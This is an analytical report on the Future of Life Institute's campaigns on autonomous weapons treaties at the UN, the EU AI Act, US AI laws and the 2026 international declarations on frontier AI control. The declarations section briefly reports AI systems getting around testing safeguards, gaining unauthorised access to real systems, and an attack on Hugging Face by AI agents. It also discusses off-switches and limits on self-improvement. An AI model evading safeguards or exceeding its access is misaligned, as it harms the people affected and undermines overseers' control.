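Tegmark's reply that vetting had caught the problem is a reasonable defence against the charge of sympathy, but it also means that FLI made the offer before checking. FLI doesn't seem to have closely checked the declaration's list of organisations either, since it contains duplicates and an entry that reads "Self". This hardly matters while the stray names belong to travel websites, but it could matter if a less harmless group were listed.

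## Diplomacy on autonomous weapons: the UN talks in Geneva

A treaty on autonomous weapons depends on diplomats in Geneva, where any one of 128 governments can block an agreement, so FLI has worked inside the talks as well as campaigning outside them. In November 2026, 98 states backed binding rules at a conference that could have started treaty negotiations. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the states agreed instead to keep working until 2028 on an instrument of uncertain legal force. FLI told the majority to pursue a treaty elsewhere.

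### What FLI does among diplomats

NGOs attend CCW meetings as observers. They can speak when the chair calls on them and talk to delegates in the corridors, but they can't object to a text, which is the most important power under the consensus rule. FLI can only try to influence the governments that have that power.

FLI's early contribution was scientific expertise. Russell briefed the diplomats as an invited expert in April 2015, three months before he signed FLI's open letter. The first film was screened in Geneva in 2017. Many countries send one or two diplomats to cover every disarmament treaty, and they can't easily judge whether a cheap drone could pick out a face in a crowd. FLI wrote its guide to autonomous weapons for readers like them.

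FLI has since hired staff to work directly with governments, and Anna Hehir leads its work on military AI. On 23 September 2026, while ministers were in New York for the UN General Assembly, FLI co-hosted a forum on autonomous weapons at Nigeria House. The other hosts were the Red Cross (ICRC), The Elders, the UN Human Rights Office and six governments: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines. FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, who wanted the CCW to start negotiating that November.

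An event like this can make a government's position harder to abandon, because a minister who has called for a treaty in public will be embarrassed if the delegation in Geneva gives way. It also brings in officials, whom other defence ministries are more likely to listen to than an NGO like FLI. Nigeria's defence minister, General Christopher Musa, said that the rules must assure states that "restraint will not undermine their legitimate security interests".

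Hehir called the forum "a pivotal moment", but FLI's account names no government that changed its position there. The hosts already favoured a treaty. Three weeks later, Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Mexico joined Ireland, New Zealand and Panama in formally proposing negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The forum may have helped these governments coordinate, but they would probably have made the proposal without it.

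FLI also pays for opinion polls to use in lobbying governments. In one, carried out by Dynata in 2026, 94 per cent of respondents in Britain wanted a treaty to control AI weapons, and the results in France and Germany were similar. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) notes that earlier Ipsos polling in 28 countries also found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons. The 94 per cent is still a weak guide to what voters would accept, because almost nobody objects to "control" and the governments in Geneva were arguing about how strict it should be.

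### From expert meetings to an agreed text

The CCW held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Its group of governmental experts began work in 2017 and in 2019 agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

Many states hoped to begin negotiating a treaty at the December 2021 review conference. The United States had proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, and Russia also opposed a treaty. The conference agreed only that the experts would meet for ten more days in 2022.

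Supporters then turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Austria led annual resolutions there. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each one in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. The committee votes are the easiest to compare.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
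| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The majority for the resolutions is very large and has hardly changed in four years. The more important change is that the United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but against those of 2025 and 2026. Russia voted against all four. Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted against the 2026 resolution.

The 163 governments that voted in October 2026 to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" may not all want a treaty, since an instrument can be a set of voluntary guidelines. The coalition's count of 98, about three-quarters of the CCW's members, is a better measure of their support for binding rules. Løvold also cites 130 countries that have signalled support for a treaty. That figure must include countries outside the CCW, which has 128 members, several of them opposed.

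In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026, and he repeated the request that October with the president of the ICRC. NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, an easier target. States missed both targets, and Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026.

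Work in Geneva continued under a narrower mandate. In 2023 the CCW's members told the expert group to "consider and formulate" the elements of a possible instrument, again by consensus and "without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let opponents of a treaty take part without conceding that there would be one. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, kept what diplomats call a rolling text, a single draft that it revised from session to session.

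Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and that a year later more than 70 did. Automated Decision Research is the coalition's own monitoring project, but it links to the published document of Brazil's statement.

The expert group adopted a text by consensus in early September 2026. The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a breakthrough, while Løvold called the result heavily watered-down. Both descriptions are defensible. Every member accepted the text, including Russia and the United States, but it had become acceptable because those two had removed or softened much of what the others wanted. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told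 the New York forum that the text was "not the ceiling, it is the floor". Hehir went further, saying that states had agreed to "a draft text" and that negotiations were the clear next step. That was optimistic, because the states had agreed on elements that an instrument might contain but had not agreed to write one.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The members of the CCW hold a review conference about every five years. At the seventh, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, they had to decide what the expert group would do next, and the meeting overran into the morning of the 21st.

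The seven countries led by Austria and Brazil proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the issue, instead suggested 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. Stop Killer Robots wanted a strict one-year limit because a two-year deadline would give opponents twice as long to weaken the text.

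Russia began by disputing the rules for observers. In the week before the conference, two smaller CCW meetings, one on mines and one on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting an agenda. According to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and wanted any member to be able to stop them. Its target was the European Union, which attends as an observer and had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The restrictions would also have applied to NGOs. The United States, Britain and Panama objected. On the opening Monday, Russia blocked the main conference's agenda too, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

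When the discussion of autonomous weapons did start, most of the room favoured negotiations. Løvold followed the wording of the mandate through the rest of the week:

1. **Early in the week.** A clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states preferred a one-year deadline.
2. **Thursday evening.** All the operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats put around words they haven't agreed on. Some delegations wanted "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
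3. **Friday afternoon.** A new draft offered negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
4. **Friday night.** The majority gave up the protocol in stages and ended with an instrument "containing binding and non-binding elements".
5. **About 2:00 on Saturday.** The text now read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
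6. **By 3:30.** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Thursday's alternative wording, "consider and formulate", came from the 2023 mandate, so its supporters were asking the conference to keep the experts' task as it was. The final wording goes slightly further, asking the experts to elaborate the instrument itself within two years rather than formulate elements of it. They must still do so by consensus, so Russia and the United States can reject the result in 2028, just as they could reject a mandate in 2026.

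It is unclear how much the United States contributed to this. Løvold names both the United States and Russia in his headline, but the specific objections he reports from the last night came from Russia. Delegates told him that Russia's chief negotiator claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. NPR reports that advocacy groups mostly blamed Russia. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel to the countries whose opposition weakened the text. The United States had voted against the resolution three weeks earlier and had helped to weaken the experts' report in September, so its position was already known. Once Russia refused to compromise, the American delegation had little need to object in public.

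Løvold's account is the most detailed, but he works for Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder, Beatrice Fihn, signed FLI's statement on superintelligence. The wire reports match his account of the outcome. In *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirms that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate".

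Thöni was more positive about the agreement. He expected the next two years to establish which weapons international law already forbids and which legal ones states could regulate. Nakamitsu called the decision a "significant achievement", then conceded that the glass was half full or half empty. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing". The two-year timetable has produced no law, and Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of it, although a diplomat who has watched these talks for years might reasonably count it as progress.

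### Taking the treaty elsewhere

FLI responded the same day with *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), in which Tegmark called the outcome "an empty agreement" and implored frustrated states to take the issue "elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard". He did not name the assembly, but the obvious candidate is the UN General Assembly, where a majority can win a vote.

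This was a change of position from two months earlier, when FLI's forum in New York had called for the CCW to begin negotiations and Hehir had presented that as the next step. It was reasonable to try the CCW first, because a government that wants to leave needs to show its allies that it tried. Belgium had warned in October that failure "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the convention.

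Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, proposed working outside the CCW before FLI did. Ahead of the conference, she urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modeled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties.

The landmine campaign left the CCW after a single failure, a 1996 review conference that tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to Ottawa, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to come back and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first draft. The final negotiations, in Oslo, allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, so when the United States asked for exceptions, the others could refuse. The United States stayed out, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997.

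Norway did the same for cluster munitions after a 2006 CCW review conference failed to start negotiations on a ban. It invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin fifteen months later. In both cases one government offered to lead, set a short deadline and admitted only states that accepted the goal.

The campaigners on autonomous weapons were more patient, and have now stayed in the talks for three review cycles. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, published after the failure of 2021, found it surprising that they had stayed for two. It gave the pandemic as one reason, since the talks had moved partly online.

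The General Assembly offers a second way around the consensus rule, with a precedent that FLI could use. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. In 2017, a conference that the Assembly had set up adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, though no country that has nuclear weapons has joined it.

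The CCW's rules don't prevent its members from doing this for autonomous weapons, but the politics are harder. By the time the conference ended, no government had publicly offered to lead as Canada did. The new mandate also gives hesitant governments an excuse to wait until 2028, which may be one reason Russia accepted it. Many of the 98 want a treaty that includes the military powers, which is the best argument for staying in the CCW. A government can support binding rules there but refuse to negotiate them without the United States.

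The older treaties have also become less attractive as models. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025, and the three Baltic states, Finland and Poland have since withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack and concluded that it was too dangerous to give up a weapon Russia kept. They would face the same question about autonomous drones, which Russia and Ukraine are already developing as fast as they can.

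So the route is open, and its value depends on what a treaty without the main producers would achieve. Such a treaty could settle a definition of autonomous weapons, stop its members from exporting them and attach some stigma to their use by others, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use them. Tegmark's statement relies on the claim that disarmament "can succeed even during times of deep geopolitical adversity". The landmine treaty is not an example of this, because states negotiated it in the relatively calm 1990s.

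### Rosert and Sauer's critique

Rosert and Sauer (2020) argue in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that the campaigners' difficulties began long before Russia rejected a verb. They compared the campaign on autonomous weapons with the successful ones on blinding lasers and landmines, looking at how each presented the issue, which actors it had to move, and which institution it used. They concluded that the coalition's strategy for getting a treaty through the CCW was unlikely to work because it copied earlier successes and did not fit this case.

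Rosert and Sauer argue that states can't ban autonomous weapons as a category. Unlike a landmine, which an inspector can hold, autonomy is a function that an army can add to a drone, a ship or a missile battery with a software update, then switch off during an inspection. They would replace the ban with a duty. *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a summary by Rosert's institute, IFSH, says states should prescribe meaningful human control over the critical functions in choosing and attacking a target. The same rule would then cover every kind of weapon, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

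In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer criticise the legal argument that campaigners borrowed from landmines. A mine can't tell a soldier from a child, so campaigners could call it indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. They made the same claim about robots, but Rosert and Sauer point out that this argument makes the weapons acceptable as soon as they can distinguish civilians from combatants. Russell had noticed the same problem and turned to the danger of mass killing. Rosert and Sauer prefer an argument based on human dignity, that a machine should not decide to kill a person however accurately it does so.

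States also have stronger reasons to keep autonomous weapons than they had to keep blinding lasers or landmines. Blinding lasers had little military value, so the major powers gave up almost nothing when they were banned in 1995. Landmines were useful, but other weapons could serve most of the same purposes. Autonomous weapons promise speed, numbers and immunity to jamming, and the countries that lead in them can block an agreement in Geneva, where decisions require consensus.

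The events of 2026 support much of this, though the coalition can fairly answer that its demand has changed. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, now asks states to "prohibit and regulate these weapons", and both Musa and the UN's negotiators talk about human control. This is close to what Rosert and Sauer recommended on the issue itself, but it has not helped with the other two problems. Russia reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" as well as to the word "negotiate", so it would presumably have rejected a duty of human control too. A better-designed demand might have won a few more supporters, but the campaign already had a large majority and still needed Moscow and Washington for unanimity.

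Earlier humanitarian campaigns did reach agreements against the interests of the strongest military powers. Rosert and Sauer accept that such campaigns can work, which is why they think the choice of strategy matters so much. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer argues that regulation within the CCW is difficult, "yet imperative and feasible". He belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which co-founded the coalition whose strategy he criticizes.

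*Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, takes the same side without directly addressing Rosert and Sauer's case. It recommends new messages, partners and tactics while keeping the approach's basic principles. This advice suits a movement that is losing treaty members, but new messages will do little to overcome a veto.

### The same obstacles for superintelligence

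Several of Rosert and Sauer's reasons apply to FLI's other campaign, some of them more strongly.

Superintelligence is also hard to ban as a category. Autonomy is a function that many weapons can have, but no existing system has reached superintelligence, so an inspector would have even less to look for. The equivalent of their solution would be a duty covering all large AI projects, such as keeping people in charge of AI research. Large AI projects need huge data centres, though, so they are easier to find than autonomy in a drone's software.

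The safety argument against superintelligence has the same weakness as the argument that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate. A campaigner who objects to superintelligence because nobody can control it has no objection left once somebody can. FLI openly accepts this in its 2025 statement, which makes scientific consensus on safety a condition for lifting the ban. The second condition, public buy-in, has roughly the same role as human dignity in Rosert and Sauer's argument, because people could still refuse a system that worked perfectly.

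The interests of the strongest states are an obstacle in both campaigns, and these states stand to gain more from AI, which could bring economic growth as well as military power. But an uncontrollable system would also threaten the state that built it, as Scher and colleagues argue in their plan for a ban. A campaign that convinced governments of this would not have to rely on shame, which the campaign against landmines depended on.

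The greatest difference is that a treaty written only by willing states, like those that came out of Ottawa and Oslo, would be close to useless against superintelligence. The landmine treaty led about 90 countries to destroy their stockpiles even without the United States and Russia, but a ban on superintelligence that left out the United States and China would bind almost nobody who could build it. The better precedent is probably the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, in which two rivals each limited a weapon they both had and checked the other's compliance. Public campaigns contributed to those treaties, but the governments negotiated them for their own reasons.

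### Who moved the states

The number of countries that back a ban or binding rules has grown from 22 in 2017 to 98, although the two figures count support for different demands. FLI has been part of the campaign throughout, but its contribution is hard to separate from everyone else's.

FLI's strongest claim to influence is that it drew attention to autonomous weapons. Sauer (2016), who had no stake in FLI, wrote in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* that the weapons had drawn widespread media coverage, particularly since FLI's open letter of the year before. But he also wrote that the subject had been rising on the UN's agenda since 2013, two years before the letter.

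The coalition drove much of that early rise. Human Rights Watch published its first long report on killer robots in 2012, before FLI existed. Duck of Minerva, a blog by international relations scholars, noted at the time that the report sharpened an argument people had been confusing with the one about drones. The blog also predicted that Human Rights Watch would bring in its old partners from the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, which is roughly what happened.

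The ICRC has a strong claim to have shaped the content of the proposals. Its position is that some autonomous weapons should be banned and the rest regulated, and FLI adopted that position in 2021. If a clause that matches one group's proposal is good evidence of influence, the evidence here points to the ICRC. Richard Lennane, the ICRC's disarmament adviser, said in October 2026 that states were preparing draft mandates in response to the joint appeal by the ICRC's president and Guterres. He was crediting his own employer, so his statement deserves the same caution as FLI's. But governments usually find it easier to cite the Red Cross or the UN than an American nonprofit. Euronews' *Countries to decide future of 'killer robots' at UN conference* (2026) names Pope Leo XIV alongside Guterres among those urging stricter rules.

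The war in Ukraine may have mattered more than any organisation. The group of countries ready to negotiate on the Dutch draft grew from 42 to more than 70 in the year when reports of civilian deaths from autonomous weapons began to come from the front. FLI, the coalition and the ICRC had warned of this for a decade, and could now point to those warnings. But armies also concluded from the war that they needed such weapons, and the American vote changed in the same period.

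By FLI's own account, more than 70 states had signed the joint statements at the CCW before the New York forum, so the forum cannot have persuaded them. Some of the 98 may have decided afterwards, but FLI has not named a delegation that did so because of its work, and no delegation seems to have said so. FLI probably did a good deal to make autonomous weapons a public issue after 2015 and supplied money, scientists and a platform to governments that already agreed with it. Most of the credit for the size of the majority belongs to the coalition, the ICRC and the supporting states.

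## Laws and declarations on frontier AI

In Geneva, FLI needs every government to agree, but ordinary laws pass by majority, and a campaigner can win some clauses while losing others. FLI argued for years that the European Union's AI Act should cover general-purpose AI. The final Act does, though it lacks several of the stricter rules FLI had drafted. Some American states have passed laws that FLI welcomed. In 2026 two groups of governments signed declarations on controlling frontier AI, but no government has prohibited superintelligence.

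### How FLI works on lawmakers

FLI's main tool is the position paper, often with wording that a legislator can copy. Brakel and Uuk wrote *FLI Position Paper* (2023) for the negotiators in the last round of talks on the AI Act. They supplied draft articles and recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law) for the changes they wanted, along with a justification. One proposed clause, 28b.5, would have made developers check how their customers were using a system and restrict access if they found a risk. Such drafts save officials work and let outsiders compare what FLI asked for with what became law.

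Companies do the same on a larger scale. *Byte by byte* (2023), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, reports that Meta sent member states a 134-page document with three columns for the positions of the EU institutions and a fourth for "Meta's suggestion". The technology industry's lobbying budgets in the EU had reached €113 million a year, up from €97 million in 2021. FLI's 2024 budget for policy research, outreach and advocacy was less than a twentieth of that.

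FLI also runs a website with the text of the AI Act, a tool for searching it and a checker that helps companies work out which rules apply to them. The site's description includes FLI's number in the EU's register of lobbyists and lists autonomous weapons as FLI's other European priority. A lawyer can use the site without sharing FLI's views, so providing information gets FLI an audience that it might not get by campaigning.

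A treaty binds only the states that join it, whereas the AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. A single government also can't block an EU law like this one. That takes at least four member states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, all voting against it or abstaining.

### General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI by use, banning a few uses, imposing strict rules on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and leaving most others almost unregulated. A general-purpose system has no single use, so it didn't fit these categories. If a small firm turned a large language model into a hiring tool, most of the duties would fall on the firm rather than the model's developer.

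FLI published its first paper on the Act that August. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (March 2022) covered ten subjects and put general-purpose systems first. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) dealt only with those systems. According to Open Future's summary, *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022), FLI argued that software spreads to new uses much faster than the EU can pass laws, so the Act should cover these systems by default, and their creators should share responsibility with the European companies that use them. In October 2022 FLI published a letter in which ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, asked for duties on developers before their systems reach the market.

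FLI had made its case at least eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which gave most politicians a reason to care. The early results were limited. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed in late 2022 that some of the high-risk rules would apply to general-purpose systems, but left the difficult details to the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) that Big Tech had got the question postponed.

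ChatGPT reopened the debate over how the EU's AI Act should treat general-purpose AI. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Members of Parliament recorded 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI that month, more than in any other month that year. Parliament's final position in June was milder. It put duties on "foundation models", large models that other companies adapt for many purposes, but did not class them as high-risk.

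Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, including ten with Google, and 12 were with civil society groups. The Observatory is itself a campaign group, but it took the figures from the officials' and politicians' own disclosures.

In autumn 2023 several governments, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged Parliament's approach. France wanted to protect its own AI industry, especially Mistral. Cédric O, a former minister advising the company, wrote that the rules would in effect forbid European language models. Together, those four states could block the law. The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December after a session of about 36 hours. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls the session unprecedented.

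This is how FLI's requests of July 2023 compare with the final Act.

| What FLI asked for | Position of the EU institutions in mid-2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| One category of general-purpose AI that includes foundation models and generative AI | The Council already had one category | One category, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk |
| Developers can't escape their duties by declaring high-risk uses off limits | Parliament had no such exemption, but the Council did | Duties on models apply whatever uses the developer forbids |
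| An AI Office, as a new EU agency | Parliament had proposed an AI Office | An AI Office, inside the Commission |
| Approval of general-purpose systems by an outside assessor | The Council preferred checks by the company itself | No outside approval |
| Checks on customers throughout a system's life | In neither text | No such duty |

FLI got most or all of what it wanted where the Council or Parliament already agreed, and failed where neither did. It failed even on the customer checks, although OpenAI favoured them and Microsoft had proposed a version for sensitive uses.

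The opponents of outside assessment were more powerful than its supporters. Microsoft asked member states to delete references to independent experts, and the American government suggested in August 2023 that such experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. Microsoft also wanted an exemption for models that a company had not put on the market. The final definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. This exclusion matters for FLI's later campaign because a law aimed mainly at products leaves a company much freer to build a dangerous system than to sell one.

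The remaining provisions are still binding. Cooley, a law firm, lists risk management, monitoring of serious incidents and model evaluation among the duties for general-purpose models. The heaviest of these duties apply to models above the computing threshold. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

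### How much of the Act is FLI's

Many other groups wanted the same rules. In April 2023 researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute published a brief, with 57 signatories, asking the EU to regulate general-purpose AI from development onwards. Gebru had attacked the pause letter two weeks earlier, so FLI and its sharpest critics were pressing the same lawmakers for much the same thing. Later that year FLI signed a letter organised by the online campaigning group Avaaz, urging negotiators not to accept voluntary codes in place of rules. Corporate Europe Observatory also signed, as did Ekō, which later collected signatures for FLI's declaration.

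FLI plays a small part in independent accounts. Gstrein and colleagues at the University of Groningen cite FLI's July paper when discussing definitions, but trace the debate over special rules to the popularity of ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory also treats ChatGPT as the turning point. The April 2023 letter by twelve members of Parliament does show some influence from the pause letter.

FLI's statement that it "helped shape" the Act is fair. FLI was involved early, and in 2022 it probably helped keep under discussion a subject that the largest companies wanted to drop. No clause in the final text is known to have come from FLI alone.

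The argument continued after the Act passed, because its duties on general-purpose models are broad and a code of practice spells out how companies can meet them. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code. According to Euronews (Kroet, 2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl found that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules for advanced AI. The American mission to the EU also objected to the code.

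Even so, the July 2025 code recovered part of what FLI had lost on outside assessment. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions. But signing is optional, and Meta declined.

### Washington and the states

FLI has had less to show for its work in Congress. In October 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, invited it to one of his closed forums on AI, where Tegmark sat with about twenty others, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The month before, the Future of Life Institute had published what it wanted from governments:

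- Anyone who accumulates large amounts of computing power should have to register it.
- Auditors should examine powerful systems for risks and bias.
- Developers should need a licence to deploy such systems, and should get one only by proving that they are safe, secure and ethical.

In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence, and left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees. Congress has not enacted any of FLI's three measures.

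President Biden's executive order, since revoked, came closer to the first of them by requiring companies to report large computing clusters. It was issued six days after Tegmark's forum, but the timing is little evidence that the forum influenced it, since officials had been writing the order for months and other people had proposed the same idea.

FLI supported California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements. In a newsletter, FLI accurately called SB 53's requirements "landmark, first-in-the-country"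 and welcomed SB 243, another California law, which requires chatbot companies to guard against suicide and remind children that they aren't talking to a person.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law similar to SB 53, in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Neither state requires a licence, and a company that publishes a weak safety plan and follows it can comply with both laws. Most of the credit belongs to the legislators who wrote the bills and the groups that worked on them from the start. In California those groups included Encode, FLI's partner in the 2023 letter on licensing.

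FLI also opposed federal preemption, in which Congress or the president overrides state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Other opponents of the ban included 40 state attorneys general and several Republican governors, who were defending their own powers. That December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

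Only Florida's government has named FLI as its partner. On 9 March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with it. FLI's *Media room* lists two products, a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a form on which people across the state can report harm from AI companion apps. FLI's role in a government's actions is rarely this clear. But DeSantis did not make a new law, and neither product restricts frontier AI. The reports might eventually give legislators documented cases of harm, which FLI has lacked in its arguments about superintelligence.

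### The 2026 declarations

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway published a joint appeal on frontier AI. It appears on the website of Finland's president, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signers wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They made three requests:

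1. Companies should develop safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region to get expert advice.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds of capability.

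The third request is the most ambitious, but the word "explore" does not commit anyone to anything. The first is ambiguous because it calls for mandatory testing but leaves the companies to write the protocols.

Counts of the signers differ. FLI wrote that 22 countries had adopted the declaration, but the original list has 22 names, including two from Finland and one from the European Commission, so it covers only 20 countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 a day later. By 25 September the total was 26, according to Perspektif's Turkish-language report *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Germany, Canada and Australia were on the list from the start. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not. Most frontier AI companies are based in the United States and China.

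The Secretary-General, António Guterres, used his farewell address the next day to ask for "responsible pacing" of AI. President Trump rejected any international scheme the same day. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already opposed all global governance of AI for the US government at a summit in India earlier in the year, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* (2026). The United States thus opposes international rules more broadly on frontier AI than on autonomous weapons, where it accepts that existing law applies.

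A smaller group of governments met in Paris on 9 November and brought in companies as signatories. Nine states and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Britain, France and Japan signed this time, but Germany, Australia and Spain did not. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

The Paris signers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, results published in a standard format, and confidential channels for whistleblowers. The developers also committed to mechanisms that can shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". The Pro-Human AI Declaration had demanded an off-switch eight months earlier, and SB 1047 had included a requirement for one before that. A company that keeps this promise could stop a dangerous training run, but it would decide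 when to do so. Developers agreed to support outside evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which leaves them free to continue as before.

FLI's influence on either declaration is hard to find. It had called for international action on AI since 2023, and its forum on autonomous weapons gave it ties to several of the governments involved. But its published responses to the September appeal only comment on the finished text, and neither declaration mentions FLI. The first declaration's signers cited recent incidents and warnings from scientists and executives. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer had also given every government a reason to act.

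### FLI's four demands

FLI responded on 24 September with *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), which called the appeals inspiring but asked for "practical solutions". It listed four measures that every country should adopt and enforce at once. Because these are national measures, a government could start without waiting for a treaty or for the US government.

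Licensing comes first, and companies would need a licence before development as well as before release, whereas in 2023 FLI had asked for licences only before release. Checking systems before development fits FLI's belief that a system may be dangerous before anyone sells it, but is much harder to carry out, as the threshold in the pause letter showed. The nearest existing rule is China's approval requirement for chatbots, which applies only to release. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission about their largest models but does not make them wait for permission.

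The second demand is liability, which could be criminal for executives. FLI had also worked on liability in Brussels. Future of Life Institute's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* lists a November 2023 paper on the AI Liability Directive, a proposed EU law that would have made it easier for victims to sue. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The Paris signers addressed large-scale harm, but they wanted clear responsibilities partly "to provide AI companies with legal certainty". Six weeks earlier, Brakel (2026) had warned in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* that governments "absolutely must not" build a liability shield for AI companies. Legal certainty can mean a clear duty to pay or a limit on what a company owes, and FLI would welcome only a clear duty to pay.

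The third is a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had already urged countries to press companies to limit self-improvement until research had made it safe, and Brakel cited him. On the day of Aguirre's statement, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect published *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which made a similar request. The idea has support beyond FLI, but no government has imposed such a limit.

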